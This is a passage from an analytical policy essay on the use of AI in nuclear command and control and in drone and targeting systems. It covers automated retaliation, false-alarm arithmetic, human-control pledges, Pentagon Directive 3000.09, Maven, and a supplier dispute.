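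Governments that fear decapitation may accept these risks anyway. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) reasoned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation looks more attractive the more a country doubts its ability to retaliate. They added that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them, which would suit Kim Jong Un's situation. Speakers in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. According to Jacquelyn Schneider, interviewed for Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players in her wargame who expected their command system to collapse often wanted algorithms to decide on retaliation, though they seldom explained how this would work.

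### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to guarantee retaliation, but an aggressor could also use automation for blackmail. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this possibility in *Out of the Loop* (2025), whose final version is titled *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

The theory starts from Schelling's problem of how to make a suicidal threat believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

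Governments can commit themselves to a nuclear threat by putting missiles on high alert, delegating authority to officers or publicly staking a leader's reputation on it. But in each case someone still has to decide to fire, and could decide not to. A computer would carry out its instructions even if the result were disastrous, unless its programmers had allowed for that. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected people to think an automated threat more likely to be carried out, and to be more willing to back down when facing one.

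The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch decision, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

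| | British public, first study | British public, second study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
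| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. They dropped that statement from the later studies because a real system might include a human override.

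All respondents first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public study, 35 percent thought after this warning that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Members of Parliament put the likelihood at 34.3 percent on average after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after an explicit threat in which Putin controlled the weapons, and 39.1 percent after one in which a computer did. An explicit threat therefore changed their estimates more than automation did.

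Automation made these politicians less willing to defy Russia but, oddly, did not make them think a nuclear attack much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for a new technology, that nobody can bargain with a computer, and that backing down from an unprecedented threat might be easier to justify. The result may also be partly due to chance. Nine points in a sample of 117 is only about ten people, and the average answer moved by 0.18 on the full seven-point scale.

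In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". The effects could be smaller in a real crisis, because a government would have to find out whether the automated system existed and was switched on. Russia could be bluffing, and it would not hand over the source code as proof, since an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. If a government thought there was a 30 percent chance that the system was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point effect would fall to less than 4 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim might work, and that recent progress in AI makes such a claim easier to believe. Their experiments did not test this, since every respondent was told that the threat was confirmed.

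A survey also can't reproduce the fear, the time pressure or the arguments with allies that would affect a real decision. The first study included a question about helping Estonia by military means other than missiles and strike aircraft, and explicit threats reduced support for that too. But respondents could not propose their own ways around the threat, such as hacking the system. A survey doesn't show whether Putin would really give up control, either. A leader who did so could not call off the attack if NATO explained over a hotline that his radars had produced a false alarm.

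The scenario concerns a threat in support of an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also deter decapitation, but that idea needs a separate test, because retaliation after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe even without automation.

### AI from warning to launch

Public statements don't make clear how much American nuclear command uses AI. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helped to analyze "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that at the Pentagon the use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis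 and office work. Both statements may be accurate, since Strategic Command can use AI to analyze large amounts of data without connecting the AI to the systems that carry a launch order.

Warning systems already use partly automatic methods to detect and track missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Other tools could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A tool that checks for broken sensors might have helped in 1980, when a faulty component at NORAD produced false signs of a Soviet attack. Better warning would make command more likely to survive, because the president could leave Washington sooner. But Horowitz and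 colleagues warned in 2019 that an enemy can design false data to fool such software, which may then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

At the assessment stage, officers decide what the warning means. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, announced plans in September 2026 for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. O'Brien cites a connection that CIA analysts missed during the Cuban missile crisis. The agency had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage site in northern Russia and later unloading in Cuba. Its analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after American commanders had planned an invasion of the island without knowing that nuclear warheads were there.

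In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to automate its assessment of the risk of an American first strike with a computer program called VRYAN. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 text, officials selected data for the program that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. Modern AI can process far more data, but its results could also be biased if its operators selected the data in the same way.

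Software could also advise a president on how to respond. It could estimate the effects of each option faster than a staff, and could still be available if key advisers failed to join the conference call. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball fears that commanders would receive an algorithm's menu of responses, with no room for more creative solutions such as a message to the other side. According to the ChinaTalk discussion, AI systems have also been more "trigger-happy" than people in simulated wars. Such advice does little to help command survive, so its benefit depends on whether it improves decisions.

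Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is using AI for cybersecurity in the communication links. AI may be more useful here than anywhere else in the chain, since hidden flaws in the network threaten every order that passes through it. But a security tool needs wide access, which an intruder who took over the tool could exploit. The tool might also mistake a genuine but unusual message for an attack and block it, and in a crisis most messages would be unusual. AI could also help route orders around damaged links, but Baran showed in the 1960s that simple rules could do this, and engineers can test simple rules more thoroughly.

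No government is publicly known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Automatic launch would let a country retaliate even after losing its leaders, but it would remove the last chance to catch an earlier error. Weapons can also operate automatically after a human decides to use them. Horowitz and colleagues considered unmanned nuclear aircraft and torpedoes, which could help a country's forces survive a first strike but might escape its control or be hacked.

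### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning tool would raise mostly false alarms, because harmless events are common and nuclear attacks are extremely rare. Suppose a tool examines N = 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests, falling debris and sensor faults. It wrongly labels a share f of them as attacks, and it detects a share d of real attacks. If a is the chance of an attack during the year, the chance that a given alarm is real is approximately

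P = da / (da + fN)

If the tool screens 10,000 harmless events a year and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it produces ten false alarms a year. If real attacks come on average once in 1,000 years and the tool detects 99 percent of them, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one over that period. About 99.99 percent of its alarms would therefore be false, even though it would classify 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly.

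The table's last column covers one week of crisis, in which officers put the chance of an attack at 10 percent and the tool processes about 192 harmless events.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in a year | Alarms that are real, ordinary year | Alarms that are real, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01% | 34% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing false alarms has mixed effects. At the lowest rate, the crew would see a false alarm about once in ten years. Any alarm in ordinary times would still be 99 percent likely to be false, but a crew that had never seen the tool make a mistake might find that hard to believe. A crew that saw ten false alarms a year would at least have practice in doubting them.

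The crisis figures depend on the officers' estimate of a 10 percent chance of attack that week. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, an alarm from the best tool in the table would be real only about a third of the time, but the officers would be almost certain it was real. A crisis also brings more harmless events that look threatening, such as exercises, dispersing bombers and extra test launches.

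Checking each alarm against a different kind of sensor can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that appear real. Suppose satellites produce ten false alarms a year and radar wrongly confirms 1 percent of them. On average, one false alarm would be confirmed every ten years. But if one AI model processed the data from both kinds of sensor, its errors could affect both results. If those errors made radar appear to confirm half of the false alarms, there would be five confirmed false alarms a year, each apparently backed by two independent sources.

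Engineers could measure a tool's false alarm rate by running it on years of harmless events. But they could only use simulations to estimate how often it would detect a real attack, and an enemy would try to make the attack look different from the simulations.

### The rule that humans decide

Most nuclear-armed states say that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to keeping human control. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes this commitment and later declarations. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Because a later administration could drop that policy, four members of Congress from both parties introduced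 the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023 to write it into law.

Washington then asked China and Russia to make the same promise. Paul Dean, a State Department official, called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", in a briefing reported in TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control* their nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the agreement is informal. They would prefer a binding one that more nuclear powers sign and write into their own laws.

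Russia's position is less clear. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that it had made no such pledge, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts it among the five recognized nuclear powers that have affirmed human control. The association notes that the wording varies by country, so the two sources may disagree about how firm a statement must be to count. It adds that India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The remaining nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. North Korea's nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if its command system is in danger.

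The wording of a rule on human control affects how much of the chain from warning to launch it covers. In a 2023 proposal, the United States asked for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The word "informing" could extend the rule to warning and assessment. A promise that humans will make the final decision covers only the end of the chain. Russia's Perimeter system would satisfy that promise as long as its crew decides whether to fire.

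Governments have not agreed on what the main terms mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" among those still without a shared definition. A human in the loop usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only step in to stop it. If the human on the loop has only a few minutes to act, the arrangement might differ little from full automation.

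Other countries could not easily check that a government was keeping its promise, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. A few lines of code could turn a system that recommends a launch into one that orders it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but think a formal commitment would still mean worse consequences for cheating. It would also make it harder for a leader to use an automated system for blackmail, because the leader has to announce the system for the threat to work.

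### What a president could check

A president who makes the final decision may still depend on software for everything he knows about the attack. For example, one program might identify a heat source as a missile. A second might combine this with other intelligence and report high confidence that an attack is under way, and a third might rank the possible responses. The president could reject the recommendation, but with about six minutes to decide, he would have no independent way to judge it.

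In 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellites' report of a missile attack because it showed suspiciously few missiles and because ground radars had not detected them, as Depp and Scharre recalled in a 2024 War on the Rocks article. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single confidence rating, Petrov might never have seen that the two conflicted.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, keeping a human in the loop used to mean that people checked and analyzed information from the command system and dealt with technical faults, in addition to approving a launch. If AI takes over that work, the remaining human has less chance of noticing an error. People also tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgment, especially under time pressure, a habit called automation bias. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore doubts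 that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to.

Designers could preserve some independence by showing officers the original sensor data and any disagreement between sources. They could also keep at least one warning channel that does not pass through the same AI. Both measures would use some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

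### Reviews and careful adoption

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of everything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants such reviews to cover AI, including programs outside the command system that feed intelligence into it. It argues that earlier reviews could assume equipment behaved largely as designed and engineers could test it adequately, but that both assumptions may fail for AI. The companies that build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

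The findings would probably stay secret, so they would do little to reassure other governments. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states also report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. He wants them to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the broad promise of human control into working safeguards.

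Several researchers think banning AI throughout the nuclear system would be a mistake. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in planning and in predictive maintenance, which uses equipment data to find parts about to fail. Because agreements to restrict AI would be hard to verify, Lin recommends that governments limit their own use of it and keep human judgment in the most important decisions. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and they think it could also give leaders more time in a crisis.

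Maintenance is a good place to begin using artificial intelligence because mistakes there do relatively little harm. If software wrongly reports that an engine on an aging E-6B relay aircraft is about to fail, mechanics lose a few hours inspecting it. If it finds a real fault, the Navy has one more aircraft available to relay an order. Mechanics would also learn quickly how often the software was right, whereas warning crews could not learn this about software that detects nuclear attacks.

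The possible gain in time is also limited. In Blair's timeline, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9. If AI helped them do so by minute 2, the president would gain two to seven minutes, which could double the time for a decision. But ground radars can't detect the missiles until they rise over the horizon, between minutes 10 and 15, so even with AI the president would be relying on satellites alone until then. The extra minutes would be most useful for getting the president and successors to safety, so that they could wait for better evidence.

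## Battlefield systems that lose contact with their commanders

No government is publicly known to let software launch nuclear weapons, but conventional drones already finish attacks after losing contact with their operators. A drone's programmers must decide in advance what it will do if its radio link fails. The enemy can defeat a drone that stops by cutting the link, but nobody can call back one that carries on. British prime ministers face the same choice in their letters to submarine captains, and Iran settled it by giving its provincial commanders standing orders. Armies in Ukraine have used both kinds of drone in combat.

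### What a drone does when its link fails

Most remotely piloted drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone and its camera picture back. The other comes from navigation satellites, and the drone uses it to calculate its position. An enemy can jam either signal, or "spoof" the navigation signal by sending a false one that makes the drone miscalculate its position.

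| Setting for a lost link | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The attack ends, and the enemy may follow the drone to its crew | Spoofing can lead the drone somewhere else |
| Loiter until the link returns | The attack stalls while the battery or fuel runs down | The drone is easy to shoot down |
| Land | The attack ends, and the enemy may capture the drone | The enemy can study its equipment and software |
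| Continue to a target the operator chose | Little, unless the jamming starts before the operator has chosen | Nobody can stop the attack if the choice was wrong |
| Search for a target and choose one | Little or nothing | The drone may attack civilians or friendly troops |

The first three settings make jamming an easy defense and can also help an enemy capture the drone. After an American RQ-170 surveillance drone came down in Iran in December 2011, an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its links and then spoofed its navigation to make it land there. American officials blamed a malfunction.

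The last two settings resemble a fail-deadly arrangement. If a drone continues to a target already chosen, the enemy must jam it earlier, hide the target behind smoke or set out decoys. If the drone chooses its own target, jamming the control link could make matters worse, because it cuts off the only person who might have noticed a mistake.

The risk that a drone will pick the wrong target depends on where it is searching. Suppose its software recognizes 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 90 civilian vehicles, it would pick out nine tanks and four or five civilian vehicles, so about a third of its targets would be wrong. If civilian vehicles replaced nine of the tanks, about 85 percent of its targets would be wrong, even though the software was just as accurate as before. An operator who lets a drone choose its targets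 therefore relies on knowing what is in the area, and that knowledge becomes more out of date the longer the drone flies.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The video often breaks up in the last few hundred meters because the drone is flying low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and is close to any jammer protecting the target.

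In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, along with bad weather, faulty parts and pilot error. The drones were still worth using because they were cheap. The institute also credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

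Russian units, and later Ukrainian ones, flew drones controlled through a hair-thin fiber-optic cable that unreeled behind them and that an enemy cannot jam. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can break off the attack until the last moment. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

The other answer is software that guides the drone at the end of its flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers toward it even if the signal is lost. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

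At a 15 percent success rate, an army needs 15 drones for a better than 90 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.85^15 = 91 percent). At 75 percent, it needs two (1 − 0.25² = 94 percent). That would explain why both armies want the software even if it noticeably raises the price of a drone. The real gain may be smaller, because units may have given the drones with the software to their best pilots or used them against easier targets.

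These drones were still a small minority in 2025. The American-German company Auterion agreed that year to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy in 2025. Other companies sold similar equipment, so the true share was higher.

Drones that choose their own targets seem to have been rarer still. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could use AI to search for and select targets. The agency had wreckage to examine, but wreckage is better evidence of what equipment a drone carried than of how often Russian crews let the software choose targets.

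For an FPV drone, the period without control is short. If the software takes over one kilometer from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometers an hour, nobody can call it back for the last 36 seconds. Long-range drones can fly without control for hours. The basic version of Russia's Geran-2 has no link to a pilot and flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. At about 180 kilometers an hour, it needs five hours to reach a target 900 kilometers away. India and Pakistan gave their forces 85 minutes' notice of their ceasefire in May 2025, so a drone on a flight that long, launched just before the agreement, could have hit its target hours after the ceasefire took effect.

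For an attack on June 1, 2025, called Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and drove them close to Russian air bases. According to the service, pilots steered the drones remotely, but some that lost their signal switched to AI and followed a planned route to a target chosen beforehand. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials said about 20 were hit and roughly half of those were destroyed.

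### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version prohibited unmanned platforms carrying them from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications."

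The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits that sentence. The new version requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before going on. A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it has to stop when it reaches those limits.

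If a drone loses its link just after its operator has selected a tank, the 2023 directive allows it to go on and hit that tank. If the tank drives out of the permitted area, the drone must break off. The drone may attack a different tank only if the department treats the drone as an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator cannot avoid this requirement by selecting "tanks" in general, because the directive accepts a particular formation of tanks as a selected target but not a model of tank.

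The distinction also determines how much scrutiny a weapon receives. A drone that only finishes attacks on targets already selected for it needs no special approval from senior officials. Most drones that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives an American example of the first kind. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that can circle before it attacks, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link.

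The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, and it requires designers to reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack. But it adds that this does not mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets". An article in War on the Rocks stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that such weapons are becoming more important because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

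Supervision is harder to reconcile with jamming. The directive exempts from senior review some defensive weapons that an operator can override, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. If the operator sits beside the weapon, jamming may not matter. But the exemptions also cover weapons that defend a base from a distance, supervised over a network. If an enemy cuts that network, the weapon keeps running without the supervision that justified the exemption, unless its designers made it switch off when it loses contact.

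These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems in service should be "robust, steerable, controllable". A week after the signing, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* appeared in early September, when the deadline was close. No replacement is publicly known, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

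### Maven's links and suppliers

The failure of a command network can affect every unit that receives targets from it, while a drone that loses its link is only one weapon. The Pentagon began its Maven program in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. The program's main product today, the Maven Smart System built by the software company Palantir, combines reports from many sensors on one map, suggests targets and helps staff match them with weapons. In the war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

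Such a system needs sensors to observe the enemy, links to carry the data, computing centers to process it, and companies to maintain the software.

| What fails | How it could happen | What commanders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An enemy destroys radars, shoots down drones or blinds satellites | Use the remaining sensors, or older pictures of targets that may have moved |
| Data links | An enemy jams signals or hits satellite terminals | Work from stored data and pass on targets by voice or messenger |
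| Computing centers | Bombing, a power cut or a cyber attack | Move the work to another center or to smaller computers in the field |
| Software supplier | A dispute, a bankruptcy or a faulty update | Keep the installed version running, change supplier or do the work by hand |

Iran hit radars and satellite communications equipment at American bases in 2026, so an enemy has already attempted what the first two rows describe. A force would keep some ability to fight in all four cases. Its pilots and gunners could still fire at targets they could see or had received earlier, and officers could still choose new ones by hand.

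They would do so more slowly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, and about 30 an hour without it. At those rates, one team would need about 13 hours to approve 1,000 targets with the system and 33 without it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven correctly recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for people, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow.

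The slower rate assumes that enough trained people are still there. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that an Army corps with Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If the Army reassigned the rest, a software failure would leave about 20 people to do the work of 2,000. A headquarters that wants a fallback has to keep more staff than the software requires and let them practice without it.

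A network can also keep working with bad information. During the Iran war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If outdated intelligence was a cause, cutting the link would have been less harmful than leaving it open, since staff would at least have noticed that the link was down.

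Software suppliers are the newest of these dependencies. Google worked on Maven at first, but after its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. The program continued because other companies took over. Replacing a supplier during a war would be harder, and a fault in a supplier's software could reach every headquarters on the same day, just as a pulse could disable every radio of one type.

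The Pentagon made a related argument when it sought unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, one of which, Claude, reportedly ran within Maven during the Iran war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

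On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

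Whatever the merits of the designation, any supplier that can change a model its customer depends on poses the same problem. The government has since addressed it more generally in the June memorandum, which contains a clause about attempts to "disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A contract can forbid a company to switch a model off, but it cannot stop an intruder from doing so through the company's systems. A copy that runs on the military's own computers and changes only with the military's consent would protect against both, but repairs would be slower.

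Directive 3000.09 does not clearly cover Maven, because it applies only to weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports on a House proposal that would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or materially influences decisions on the use of force.

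Maven's weaknesses could also matter for nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint command network includes a plan to integrate nuclear command and control with that network. Closer integration makes an attack on conventional targeting more likely to damage links that nuclear forces share.

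### Doubt about jamming

An enemy that plans to open a war by jamming has to guess how the other side's drones will behave when they lose contact. Suppose a government facing 1,000 drones expects to cut the links of 800. If those 800 return home, 200 drones attack, but if they continue, all 1,000 do. A government that thinks both equally likely should expect 600 on average, but has to prepare for 1,000. China would face this problem if it attacked Taiwan and could not tell whether jamming would stop American and Taiwanese drones.

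This doubt probably deters less than doubt about nuclear retaliation. A thousand drones can sink ships and destroy air bases, but they cannot destroy a country in an afternoon, and a government that badly wants a war may accept the losses. The United States and Israel accepted attacks by far more than a thousand Iranian missiles and drones. Russia and Ukraine have kept attacking each other although each knows that many of the other's drones will get through.

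Doubt about drones also fades with use, because the opposing army can jam some, watch what they do and revise its estimate. If it starts with no idea how they will behave and sees 18 of 20 jammed drones continue, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one continues at (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 86 percent. A software update can make that estimate worthless, but the army can then test again. Doubt about drones is therefore greatest before a war begins, when neither side has seen the other's wartime settings. Nobody can run repeated tests like these to learn whether a nuclear launch order would arrive.

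That is also when an attack that nobody can recall is most dangerous. Suppose a government sends 100 drones toward a border as a warning and then decides to call them back. If each has an independent 98 percent chance of receiving the recall, the chance that all of them do is 13 percent (0.98^100). The other side has every reason to start jamming when it sees the drones coming, and that would reduce the chance to nearly zero. Jamming would end the danger if the drones were programmed to return when they lose contact, but if they were programmed to continue, it would block the recall and cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

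The other side may anticipate this and bomb the launch sites while the drones are still on the ground. The owner could lower the risk by setting its drones to return if they lose contact during a crisis, and to continue only once a war has started. But the other side couldn't check a software setting by satellite, so it would have to trust what the owner said.

Spider's Web shows how such an attack could affect nuclear forces. The bombers Ukraine hit had fired conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they are also part of Russia's nuclear arsenal. Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. The attack did not damage Russia's nuclear missiles or submarines, and Moscow responded with conventional strikes. If the targets had been command posts or warning radars, and the drones had already lost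 contact with their operators, Ukraine could not have called off the attack even if Moscow had threatened nuclear retaliation while the drones were in the air.
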